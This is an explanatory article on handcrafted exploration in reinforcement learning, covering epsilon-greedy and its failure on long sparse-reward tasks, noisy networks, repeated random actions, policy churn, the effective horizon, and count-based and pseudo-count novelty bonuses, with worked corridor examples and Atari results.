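# Handcrafted exploration in reinforcement learning: random actions, novelty bonuses and their limits

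## Why does a learning agent need to be made to explore?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Researchers call the program the agent, and whatever it interacts with (a game, a robot's surroundings) the environment. The agent learns from data that its own behaviour produces, not from a set of right answers to copy. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, say that this distinguishes reinforcement learning from other kinds of machine learning and often limits how good an agent can become, because an agent that visits only a small part of its environment learns only about that part.

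Exploration means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. An agent that follows its current estimates explores little, so designers usually add a rule that makes it explore more. A very small maze can illustrate why this is needed.

### A corridor with a coin and a treasure

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of eight squares. The leftmost square holds a coin worth 1 point, and the rightmost holds a treasure worth 10. The agent starts one step from the coin and six steps from the treasure. Collecting either one ends the attempt and returns the agent to the start.

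The state is the situation the agent must act in, which here is the square it stands on. (In a video game, the state is usually the last few screens, because a single screen does not show which way things are moving.) The actions are "left" and "right". After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward. The reward is 0 for a step onto a bare square, 1 for the coin, and 10 for the treasure. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. An episode is one run from the start to an ending.

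What the agent has to maximize is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end and makes shorter routes to a reward worth more. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. In the corridor, with γ = 0.9, going straight for the coin gives a return of 1, while going straight for the treasure gives 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, so the treasure is the better goal.

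Whether the treasure is a better choice than the coin depends on the discount factor γ, which the designer chooses. Below about 0.63, the treasure's discounted value is lower than the coin's, so the agent should take the coin. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. At γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce a reward's value, which creates a different problem. Murphy illustrates it with a similar corridor, where both directions from the middle square can have the same value because an agent that sets off the wrong way can still turn round and reach the goal later.

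The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows a given policy. The value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking that action first and following the policy afterwards. If the agent had the correct Q for the best possible policy, it could act well just by taking the action with the highest Q in each state, which is called the greedy policy. But the agent begins without correct values and has to estimate them from experience.

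### How the agent gets stuck

A standard way to learn these estimates is Q-learning. After each step from state s to state s′, the algorithm moves the estimate for the action just taken a little way toward what the step revealed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the step size, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. If α is 0.5 and every estimate starts at 0, the two actions are tied at first. If the agent happens to go left, it collects the coin and its estimate for "left" rises to 0.5, while its estimate for "right" stays at 0. A greedy agent therefore keeps going left, and the estimate for "left" climbs to 0.75, then 0.875, and on toward 1. More training only widens the gap between the two estimates, even though the agent has never tried going right.

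One step to the right would not help either. The neighbouring square is bare and its estimates are 0, so the update adds 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0. No estimate on that side changes until the agent reaches the treasure, and the first arrival changes only the estimate for the last step. With this one-step rule, each further successful trip extends the change one square back. The estimate for "right" at the start first changes on the sixth successful trip, and it takes several more to exceed the estimate for the coin.

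Q-learning's estimates are guaranteed to converge on the correct values only if the agent keeps visiting every combination of state and action infinitely often, as Yuan (2022) explains in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A greedy agent breaks this condition in its first episode. It settles into a local optimum, a policy that looks best only compared with what the agent has already tried.

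An agent that keeps looping through small rewards has not necessarily failed to explore. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, observe that in some video games an agent can reach its maximum score this way while ignoring what a human player would consider the point of the game. More exploration would not help in those games, because the problem is in the reward.

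Exploring also takes time the agent could spend collecting rewards it already knows about. Suppose the agent in the corridor has 100 episodes and spends ten of them, earning nothing, on finding the treasure and learning the way to it. It then earns 900 points in the remaining 90 episodes, while an agent that always takes the coin earns 100 in total. If the right-hand end is empty, the agent has missed out on the ten points it could have earned from the coin during those ten episodes. It cannot tell in advance whether the treasure is there. This is the exploration–exploitation trade-off, in which the agent has to divide its time between using what it has already learned and looking for something better. Yuan illustrates it with a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Playing them all equally wastes many coins on bad machines, but settling early on the one that has paid best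 so far may mean choosing the wrong one.

### Sparse reward

Without the coin, the agent has nothing to learn from until it first reaches the treasure. Every reward before then is 0, so every update adds 0 to 0. Researchers call a reward sparse when it is zero except after rare events, such as reaching a goal.

An agent moving at random would soon find the treasure in a corridor of eight squares, but it would be less likely to succeed in a larger environment. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) uses a task in VizDoom, a research platform built on the first-person shooter game Doom. The map has nine rooms joined by corridors, and the agent can move forward, left or right, or do nothing. It receives +1 if it finds a vest in one particular room and zero otherwise. From the farthest room, even a perfect policy needs about 350 steps,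 and the episode ends after 2,100. Pathak and colleagues judge that relying on chance to reach the goal is likely to be futile in all but the simplest environments.

A designer can sometimes avoid this problem by writing a denser reward, such as one that rewards the agent for every step closer to the vest. But the designer then has to know where the vest is and how to measure progress toward it, and in many tasks nobody has that knowledge. In two-player games such as Go, an agent can instead train against copies of itself. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on exploration by tree search, says that the problem is much harder outside self-play and that systematic exploration under sparse reward "remains poorly understood".

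### Paying the agent to explore

The approach with the longest history is to give the agent a second source of reward. The reward that comes from the task itself, such as a game score or the +1 for the vest, is the extrinsic reward. An intrinsic reward, or bonus, is an extra reward that the agent's own software computes, for example for reaching a state it has seldom seen or for an event it failed to predict. The term comes from psychology, where intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake. Training then uses the sum of the two, with a number β, the bonus weight, to set the proportion:

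r = r_ext + β·r_int

This sum is the mixed objective. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), a paper on bonuses that tolerate random noise, uses exactly this form. Pathak and colleagues add the two rewards without a separate weight because their bonus already includes a scaling factor, η, that serves the same purpose.

The choice of β matters a good deal. Suppose the coin is back in the corridor, and the agent has already collected it but has never reached the treasure. The agent also gets a bonus of 1, weighted by β, whenever it enters a square for the first time. Walking right takes it across five bare squares before the treasure, and with γ = 0.9 the bonuses for those squares have a discounted total of about 4.1 before weighting. Until the agent finds the treasure, they are its only incentive to go right instead of taking the coin. At β = 0.1 they are worth only 0.41, less than the coin's 1, so the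 agent still goes for the coin. At β = 1 they are worth 4.1, so it walks right, even if there is no treasure there. The agent's choice changes at a β of about 0.24. Nobody could calculate that value without a map of the corridor, so in practice designers find a usable weight by trying several.

A bonus of this kind changes the reward from which the agent learns, and only for steps the agent has taken. *Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), in which a model called Jev rates how unfamiliar the agent's experience is, states that only the rating of the executed action enters training. Because the bonus does not choose actions, something else has to produce the first step to the right, usually a policy that keeps some randomness in its choices.

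The bonus also shrinks as the agent becomes familiar with a place, so the policy is trained on a reward that keeps changing. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* criticizes the whole approach for this and argues that repeatedly retraining a policy to reach whatever is currently new wastes experience. The learning algorithm also receives only the sum of bonus and score, so a point of bonus counts as much as a point of score. *Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* acknowledges that, with its own bonuses, nothing guarantees that the best policy for the sum is also the best policy for the task.

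### What "handcrafted" means

Random actions and novelty bonuses are both handcrafted, meaning that the designer fixes the rule for exploring and the agent does not learn it. The most common random rule, ε-greedy, replaces the greedy action with a random one some small fraction of the time. Amin and colleagues call such methods undirected because they ignore what the agent has or has not yet tried, and call bonus methods directed because they use that information. Some bonuses are computed by neural networks that keep learning throughout training, as in the curiosity module of Pathak and colleagues. Even there, the designer chooses to reward prediction errors, and training never changes that choice. The alternative is learned exploration, in which the agent learns how to explore by practising on many earlier tasks.

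### The algorithms and tests that recur

Four learning algorithms appear again and again in this literature, and each can take a bonus simply by training on the mixed objective.

- DQN (deep Q-network) is Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table of estimates. It learns from screen images and re-uses stored past experience, and it was the first algorithm to reach human-level scores on a large fraction of Atari games.
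- Rainbow, by Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), is DQN with six later improvements combined in one agent. One of the six, noisy networks, is itself an exploration method.
- A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) trains a policy directly, alongside a value estimate that steadies the learning, and runs many copies of the agent in parallel. Pathak and colleagues used it with twenty.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) also trains a policy directly, and limits how far a single update can change it.

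Most of the tests are video games. The Arcade Learning Environment offers dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. The agent generally sees the same picture as a human player and tries to raise the score. Many of these games award points often. Montezuma's Revenge is the standard exception, where the player has to get past a series of hazards to fetch a key before scoring anything. Machado and colleagues trained one agent on 60 games and found that it stopped improving on Montezuma's Revenge because it could not find any further rewards. Hosu and Rebedea considered ε-greedy so weak on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, another hard game, that in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) they started their agent from positions human players had already reached.

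The Atari console had no source of randomness, which matters for judging any exploration method. The same sequence of button presses nearly always leads to the same result, so an agent can score well by memorizing a sequence without responding to the screen. To prevent this, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions, which give the game a 25% chance at every time step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. They tested the change on the Brute, an algorithm that only searches for good sequences and replays them. Its average score in the game Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123.

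## How does acting at random explore, and when is it enough?

The simplest remedy for an agent stuck on the coin is to make it take a random action now and then. The ε-greedy rule does this with a single number, ε, which the designer sets between 0 and 1. At every step the agent goes through the same routine:

1. It works out its estimate Q(s, a) for each action available in the present state.
2. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below ε, it picks one of the actions with equal probability. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimate.
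3. It carries out the action, receives the reward and the new state, and updates its estimates.

In ε-greedy exploration, the random pick can also land on the greedy action. With |A| actions, the greedy one therefore has probability 1 − ε + ε/|A|, and each of the others has ε/|A|. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this form. For four actions and ε = 0.1, the greedy action has a probability of 92.5% and each of the others 2.5%. Programs usually break ties by taking the first action in the list, so under sparse reward, an agent whose estimates are all zero will mostly repeat that action.

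Q-learning works well with this rule because its update uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent actually does next. The agent can therefore act partly at random and still learn the value of acting greedily. DQN also reuses stored experience, so one lucky step can contribute to many later updates. The original version, described in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), stored the last million frames and drew 32 random examples at a time, with no preference for the rare ones that contained a reward.

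Most designers lower ε during training. The estimates are useless at the start, so ignoring them does no harm, but later a random action can ruin a good run. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε linearly from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames of a ten-million-frame run, then kept it there. Hessel and colleagues report that DQN's schedule lasted four million frames and that later versions ended at 0.01. The four-million-frame schedule may be the same as the one-million-frame one, since the agent chooses an action only on every fourth frame. Rainbow sets ε to 0 and relies on noise inside the network. Only the versions tested without that noise used ε-greedy, with ε falling to 0.01 within 250,000 frames.

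Outside a simulator, random actions can do harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that a drone cannot crash thousands of times to learn and that a medical system cannot try dangerous treatments at random.

### Other places to put the noise

When ε-greedy picks at random, it is as likely to choose an action the agent rates a close second as one it rates disastrous. Softmax sampling, also known as Boltzmann exploration, gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where a higher temperature τ makes the choices more even. With value estimates of 1, 0.8 and −1 and τ = 0.5, the agent takes the three actions about 59%, 40% and 1% of the time. The agent tries actions it rates as bad less often this way, but if one of those estimates is wrongly low, it is slow to correct the error.

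A3C and PPO draw every action from the policy they are learning, so they explore for as long as it stays spread over several actions. Training tends to concentrate it. Designers therefore often add an entropy bonus to the training objective, where the entropy of the policy in a state is

H = −Σ π(a|s)·log π(a|s)

With two actions, the entropy is 0.69 when the policy chooses each equally often and 0.20 when it chooses one 95% of the time. The entropy bonus rewards only the spread of the policy. Unlike a novelty bonus, it does not depend on how often the agent has seen the state.

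Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, put the randomness into the weights of the network. An ordinary layer turns its input x into y = w·x + b. A noisy layer computes

y = (μ_w + σ_w ⊙ ξ_w)·x + μ_b + σ_b ⊙ ξ_b

where ξ_w and ξ_b are random noise, ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and training adjusts both the averages μ and the noise levels σ. The value-based agents then act greedily on the perturbed network. One draw of noise changes the agent's behaviour in many states at once and in a coordinated way, which separate coin tosses at each step cannot do. In the DQN version, however, the agent draws new noise before every action, so the coordination does not last. The A3C version keeps the same noise for several steps.

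On 57 Atari games, noisy layers raised DQN's median score from 83 to 123 and A3C's from 80 to 94, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player 100. Fortunato and colleagues caution that part of the gain may come from easier optimization, because the noise also changes the function that training minimizes. They had expected training to push the noise toward zero, but in three of the five games they examined, the noise in one of the two layers grew. When Hessel and colleagues replaced Rainbow's noisy layers with ε-greedy, the median score fell. Scores dropped sharply in several games, though they rose slightly in a few.

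### Ten right moves in a row

Random actions fail when the reward lies at the end of a long sequence of correct actions. Suppose an agent has to step right ten times in a row to reach a treasure, and one step left ends the attempt. An agent that chooses left or right with equal probability succeeds with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or once in 1,024 attempts on average.

Now suppose that "left" is the greedy action in every square, perhaps because stepping left earns a coin, and that ε = 0.1. The agent acts at random one time in ten, and half of those random actions are "right", so each correct step has probability 0.05. Ten in a row have probability 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹³. At a thousand attempts a second, the first success would take more than three hundred years on average. An agent that ignored its estimates and always acted at random would succeed ten billion times as often.

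The agent is far more likely to succeed if it already goes right in the first nine squares and errs only in the last. It then succeeds with probability 0.95⁹ × 0.05, or about once in 32 attempts. So ε-greedy thoroughly searches behavior close to what the agent already does, but hardly searches further away.

The same arithmetic shows the risk of lowering ε on a schedule. If ε falls before the agent has first found the treasure, its chance of finding it on each attempt drops from 1 in 1,024 to almost zero. Lowering ε does help once the agent has learned the whole path, because random steps spoil 40% of its attempts at ε = 0.1 but only 5% at ε = 0.01.

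The result is similar in the eight-square corridor with the coin and the treasure, even though a step back did not end the episode there. An agent that moves at random reaches the treasure before the coin in one episode out of seven. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 and "left" as its greedy action does so in about one episode out of 50 million.

### The worst case and the myopic exploration gap

The corridor is a small example of a general result that, in the worst case, the amount of experience ε-greedy needs grows exponentially with the length of the task. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) credit this result to Osband and colleagues in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*.

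Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that every learning algorithm is exponentially slow on some deterministic task, needing about T·Aᵀ/2 steps of experience when the task has A actions and T steps. In such a task only one sequence of actions earns any reward, and the agent can only try sequences one by one. The case against random exploration is that it can be this slow even when there are few states and a systematic method would be fast. One such method, R-MAX, treats every untried action as if it were highly rewarding. In a deterministic task with S states it needs at most S·A·T steps, or a few hundred for the ten-step corridor.

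Dann and colleagues asked when ε-greedy does learn efficiently. Their answer is a quantity they call the myopic exploration gap, α, defined for each set of value estimates f that the agent might hold. When the states fit in a table, it is

α(f) = max (1/√c)·[V(π′) − V(π_f)]

The maximum is over all alternative policies π′ and all numbers c ≥ 1 that satisfy, for every state x, action a and step h,

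μ_h(x, a | π′) ≤ c·μ_h(x, a | explore)

μ_h(x, a | π_f) ≤ c·μ_h(x, a | explore)

Here V is a policy's expected return from the start, π_f is the greedy policy for the estimates f, and "explore" is π_f with ε-greedy noise added. The symbol μ_h stands for the probability that an agent following the given policy is in state x and takes action a at step h.

The bracket measures how much better π′ is than the agent's current policy, and c measures how much more often π′ visits its states and actions than the exploring agent does. The gap is large when the agent can easily reach some better policy through random deviations. That policy need not be the best one, since a modest improvement within easy reach can guide learning better than a large one that the agent almost never finds.

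In the ten-step corridor, with the treasure worth 1 and the coin left out, the only better policy is to go right all the way. The exploring agent completes that path with probability 0.05¹⁰, so c is 20¹⁰ and α is 1/20⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. Dann and colleagues prove that the number of episodes in which the agent still uses an inferior policy is at most of the order of

H²·d/α²

apart from logarithmic factors. H is the length of an episode, and d measures how complicated the possible value functions are. (In a table, d is at most the number of state–action pairs.) For the corridor 1/α² is 20¹⁰, the same 10¹³ that came from counting attempts. They also construct tasks in which ε-greedy needs on the order of S/α² episodes, so no better analysis could remove the dependence on α.

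The gap is large in two kinds of task. In one, the agent's actions make little difference to where it goes next. If they make none at all, α is at least √(ε/A) times the agent's shortfall from the best return, however long the episode. In the other, there are rewards along the way. Dann and colleagues describe a grid where someone has left a breadcrumb, worth a small reward, every B steps along the shortest path. The gap is then at least

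(1/2H)·(ε/A)^(B/2)

so the distance between crumbs takes the place of the length of the whole path in the exponent. With a crumb every two squares in the ten-step corridor, the agent needs only two lucky steps at a time. Its chance of reaching the next crumb is 1 in 400 at the start and still about 1 in 600 for the last stretch.

Breadcrumbs can also lead away from the goal. In another version of the grid, they run to a far corner, and the ε-greedy agent learns to follow them and stay there. Finding the goal from that corner again takes exponentially many episodes. The coin in the corridor has the same effect. A dense reward therefore helps ε-greedy only if each small improvement in reward leads toward the large one.

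These guarantees assume that the network can represent the correct values and that each round of training finds the best fit to the data. Laidlaw and colleagues consider the resulting bounds impractical and often too loose to be informative about real tasks.

### Repeating the random action

Part of the trouble in the corridor is that each random action is independent of the last. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) points out that under ε-greedy, every sequence of k exploratory actions has the same probability, (ε/|A|)ᵏ. Ten random steps to the right are as likely as any particular ten-step mix of left and right, whatever the value of ε. In open space, the steps in most sequences largely cancel out. In a grid where the greedy policy walked straight down, the paper's agent rarely left a narrow band around that line, even with ε = 0.5.

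Their remedy is to repeat the random action. When the rule calls for exploration, the agent picks a random action, draws a duration n, and repeats the action n times before returning to its policy. The probability of duration n is proportional to n^(−2), a long-tailed distribution that ecologists also use to describe how animals search for food. About 61% of the durations are a single step, as in ordinary ε-greedy, and about 6% are ten steps or more.

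That small tail makes long runs to the right much more likely in the corridor. With ε = 0.1, the chance that the agent starts by exploring, picks "right" and keeps going for at least ten steps is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.064, or about 1 in 310, compared with 1 in 10¹³ before.

The new rule clearly beat ordinary ε-greedy on four small tasks with sparse rewards, including one much like the corridor. Dabney and colleagues then tested it on 57 Atari games by adding it to Rainbow and to R2D2, a larger agent that has a memory and plays many games in parallel. In the table below, a median score of 1 is human level. The human gap measures how far the agent falls short of human players on average, so lower is better.

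| Agent | Median score | Human gap |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 16.44 | 0.102 |
| R2D2 with repeated random actions | 17.77 | 0.077 |
| Rainbow | 2.03 | 0.139 |
| Rainbow with ε-greedy | 2.26 | 0.143 |
| Rainbow with repeated random actions | 2.30 | 0.130 |

The medians rose only a little, and most of the benefit came in the hard-to-explore games. Novelty bonuses often did better still on those games but lost much more on the others. The table also weakens the case for noisy layers, because standard Rainbow, which relies on them, scored lower here than the version with ε-greedy. Hessel and colleagues had found the reverse.

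Repeating an action helps only where that action stays useful. If the corridor required the agent to alternate "right" and "left", and the greedy action was wrong in every square, the agent would need to start a new one-step exploration each time, and its chances would be nearly a hundred times worse than with ordinary ε-greedy. Dabney and colleagues expect their method to do badly in mazes with frequent turns and in grids full of mines, and they note that an agent can waste thousands of steps walking into a wall.

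### Why so crude a rule often works

DQN learned dozens of Atari games with ε-greedy, even though worst-case analysis suggests that ε-greedy should fail on most long tasks. Two lines of research may explain why. One finds that deep networks explore more than their designers intended, and the other finds that many benchmark tasks need less exploration than their length suggests.

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often the greedy action changes during training. In a typical DQN run on Atari, one update changed it in about 10% of all states. They had asked more than fifty practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median guess was 1,000. Over ten million updates, the greedy action in an average state changes a million times. Most of these changes bring no improvement. In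 Pong, the policy kept changing in about 5% of states per update after the score stopped rising.

The favoured explanation for this churn is that updates to a deep network are noisy and each one shifts the network's outputs for all states, including those it was not training on. Churn fell dramatically when a linear model replaced the deep network. The corridor calculation assumed a table, where an update changes one entry and "left" stays greedy everywhere else. In a network, an update can flip the greedy action to "right" in several squares at once, most easily where the two actions' estimated values are close.

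To test whether churn helps the agent explore, Schaul and colleagues trained a variant of DQN on several Atari games in four ways. The standard agent used ε = 0.01. Setting ε to 0 made little difference in many of the games. A third version kept ε at 0.01 but chose its actions with an old copy of the network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames. This removed much of the churn from its behaviour and sometimes lowered the score. With both changes, performance collapsed in most games. Random actions or churn alone were therefore often enough, although the runs with ε = 0 still began with the usual random phase for the first 2% of training.

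This result complicates any comparison of exploration methods, since an agent testing one rule is also exploring through churn. It also suggests that churn is useful, which other researchers dispute. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) treats churn as a fault that biases later updates, and proposes ways to reduce it. Both views can be right, because training seems to produce far more churn than exploration needs. When Schaul and colleagues refreshed the copy of the network that chooses actions only about every 1,000 updates, the agent kept most of the benefit for exploration.

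Research on task difficulty starts from the surprising observation that random play can be enough to find the best policy. In the eight-square corridor from before, with both the coin and the treasure in place and γ = 0.9, an agent that steps left at the start gets 1. If it steps right and then moves at random until the episode ends, it gets about 1.2 on average, because it sometimes reaches the treasure. The same comparison favours "right" in every other square. An agent could therefore find the best policy by playing entirely at random, recording the average return of each action in each square, and then picking the action with the higher average.

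Laidlaw and colleagues tested how often it is optimal to choose the action with the highest expected return if all later actions are random. They built complete tables of states for 155 deterministic tasks from Atari games, Procgen games and MiniGrid grid worlds, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. This way of choosing actions was optimal in 104 of the tasks. PPO solved 80 of those 104 within five million steps, but only 15 of the other 51.

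They turned the observation into a simple algorithm. At the first step it tries each action m times, finishing every episode with random play, and then fixes the action with the best average return. It does the same for the second step, the third, and so on. If that is not enough, it tries every sequence of k actions before the random play begins. With episodes of T steps, the whole procedure takes T²·Aᵏ·m steps of experience, which equals T²·Aᴴ if

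H = k + log_A(m)

The effective horizon of a task is the smallest H that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding the best policy. (This H is unrelated to the entropy and the episode length above.) The effective horizon replaces the length T in the exponent of the worst-case formula. In the ten-step corridor, random play after a correct first step reaches the treasure once in 512 tries on average, so m must be in the hundreds and H is about 10, no better than T. If every correct step earned a point, H would hardly depend on the length of the corridor. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. PPO and DQN each solved that task in under 1.5 million steps, whereas the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps.

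Across the tasks that the algorithms solved, estimates based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience PPO needed and 0.74 with the amount DQN needed. Estimates from the worst-case formula had correlations of 0.24 and 0.15, respectively.

The two theories differ on one practical technique, which adds rewards for progress in a way that leaves the best policy unchanged. Dann and colleagues calculate that these rewards do not affect α, and they attribute the technique's success to the estimates' initial values. The effective horizon does change with these rewards. In tests on MiniGrid, the learning speedups it predicted correlated moderately with the actual speedups, at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

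In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) repeated the analysis on all 155 tasks with sticky actions, so that a memorized sequence would no longer be enough. In more than half of the tasks, acting greedily on the random policy's values still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return. They also wrote a version of the algorithm that learns with a neural network and explores only at random. It matched PPO and DQN in 85% of the tasks that both solved, and it never succeeded where both failed.

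The effective horizon is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them, because computing it requires the full table of states, which nobody has for a new problem. It also doesn't account for an agent's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. The tasks are benchmarks, many of them arcade games that give points often, so random play may solve a smaller share of tasks elsewhere.

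ε-greedy did poorly in a recent application outside games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained a DQN variant to adjust a setting of a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, while the algorithm ran. The agent stagnated, and more random actions did not help, since its learning curves were almost indistinguishable for values of ε from 0.2 to 0.5. The researchers then changed the reward.

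## How can novelty be measured and paid for?

The simplest way to measure novelty is to count visits. In a task with few states, the agent can keep a table of them and receive a bonus of

β/√n(s)

each time it arrives in state s, where n(s) is the number of visits so far, including this one. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Some versions count pairs of state and action, n(s, a), so that an untried action in a familiar state also earns a large bonus. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) traces the first exploration bonus in tasks with many states to a 1990 algorithm called Dyna-Q+, whose bonus depended on how recently the agent had visited a state, not on how often.

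### Why the square root?

The square root appears because the uncertainty of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Suppose an action pays a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent has tried it n times. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the true mean lies within

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the observed average with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.43 after 10 tries, 0.21 after 40 and 0.04 after 1,000. Adding a bonus of this shape raises each estimate to roughly the highest value that the data still allow. An agent that acts greedily on the raised estimates either does well or finds out that an estimate was too high. The formula treats all states as equally uncertain after n visits, however, so it can favour the less informative of two actions.

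Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, proved that such a bonus works. In their algorithm, MBIE-EB, the agent records the average reward R̂ for each state and action, and the fraction T̂ of times that each next state followed. It then solves

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ·Σ T̂(s′|s, a)·max Q(s′, a′) + β/√n(s, a)

for all states and actions together, and takes the action with the highest Q. If β is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent's policy comes within ε of the best possible return at all but about

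S²·A/(ε³·(1 − γ)⁶)

steps, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and ε here is the shortfall that the designer will tolerate, not the ε of ε-greedy.

With high probability, the raised Q never falls below the true optimal value. The proof uses this to show that, at any moment, the agent's policy is either close to optimal or has a fair chance of soon reaching a state-action pair it has tried too seldom. Each pair has been tried enough after a fixed number of visits, so the second case can occur only a limited number of times. The guarantee limits how many poor steps the agent takes but not when it takes them. The agent may reach some part of the environment very late, and will then make new mistakes there.

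The formula is useless as a forecast, giving more than 100 billion steps for the eight-square corridor with rewards scaled to at most 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. It is useful because it grows slowly. Doubling the number of squares multiplies its result by four, whereas doubling the length of the ten-step corridor raises the ε-greedy agent's expected number of attempts from about 10¹³ to 10²⁶. *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (2018) notes that later count-based algorithms have better guarantees.

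A bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of tries, can make the agent stop exploring too soon. After 100 tries, a bonus of 1/n has fallen to a hundredth of its value after one try, but the uncertainty of the average has fallen only to about a tenth. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes Kolter and Ng's 2009 proof that, for any bonus of at most β/nᵖ with p above 1/2, there is some task in which the agent has a more than 15% chance of missing the standard that MBIE-EB meets. This is a worst-case result. In a small test task called Chain, an agent using Kolter and Ng's own 1/n bonus found the best policy with less experience than an algorithm with the stronger guarantee.

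### Why counting fails on images

A table of visit counts is of little use if the agent rarely sees the same state twice. An Atari screen shrunk to 42 × 42 pixels with eight shades of grey still has about 10¹⁵⁹³ possible images. In the game Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The chicken may reach the far side a thousand times, but the cars are in different places each time, so each arrival produces a new frame with a count of one. Nearly every frame then earns the full bonus, which gives the agent no reason to prefer one place over another. *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when states vary continuously, as a robot's joint angles do, the probability of visiting the same state twice can be zero.

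### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to give a sensible count to a frame that the agent has never seen. They start from a density model, a program that learns from the frames so far and assigns a probability to any frame. Let ρ be the probability of a frame before the model trains on it, and ρ′ its probability after the model has trained on it once. If the model were simply counting, with N sightings of this frame among n frames in total, the two probabilities would be

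ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

Bellemare and colleagues treat N and n as unknowns and solve for them. The first equation gives N = ρn. Substituting this into the second gives ρn + 1 = ρ′n + ρ′, so n = (1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ), and therefore

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

This N is the pseudo-count. If ρ = 0.02 and ρ′ = 0.03, then N = 0.02 × 0.97/0.01 = 1.94, and the bonus 1/√N is 0.72 before weighting. If ρ′ were only 0.021, N would be 19.6 and the bonus 0.23. A familiar frame changes the model little, so its pseudo-count is high.

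Every image is extremely improbable, so a low probability alone does not make a frame novel. The pseudo-count N depends instead on how much the frame's probability rises, relative to its original value, after the model trains on it. When the probabilities are tiny, N is close to 1/(ρ′/ρ − 1), so a frame whose probability rises by a thousandth of its value has a pseudo-count of about 1,000. The formula also needs a model that never assigns a frame a lower probability after training on it, or the count would be negative.

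Their density model, CTS, predicts the shade of each pixel from neighbouring pixels above it and to its left, and multiplies the predicted probabilities. To test it on Freeway, they had the agent alternate between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking up for 250,000. The pseudo-count for the chicken at the top of the screen was almost zero at its first crossing, then grew with the number of crossings. It stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position, as it should have, because by the end the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times. But the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, and their ratio was different.

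### Montezuma's Revenge in 2016

Bellemare and colleagues then added the bonus β/√(N + 0.01) to a version of DQN, with β = 0.05, so a completely new frame earned a bonus of 0.5. After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, compared with two for the agent without it. The agent with the bonus had an average score of 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames. Most published agents at the time scored close to zero. The best of the five runs consistently reached 6,600.

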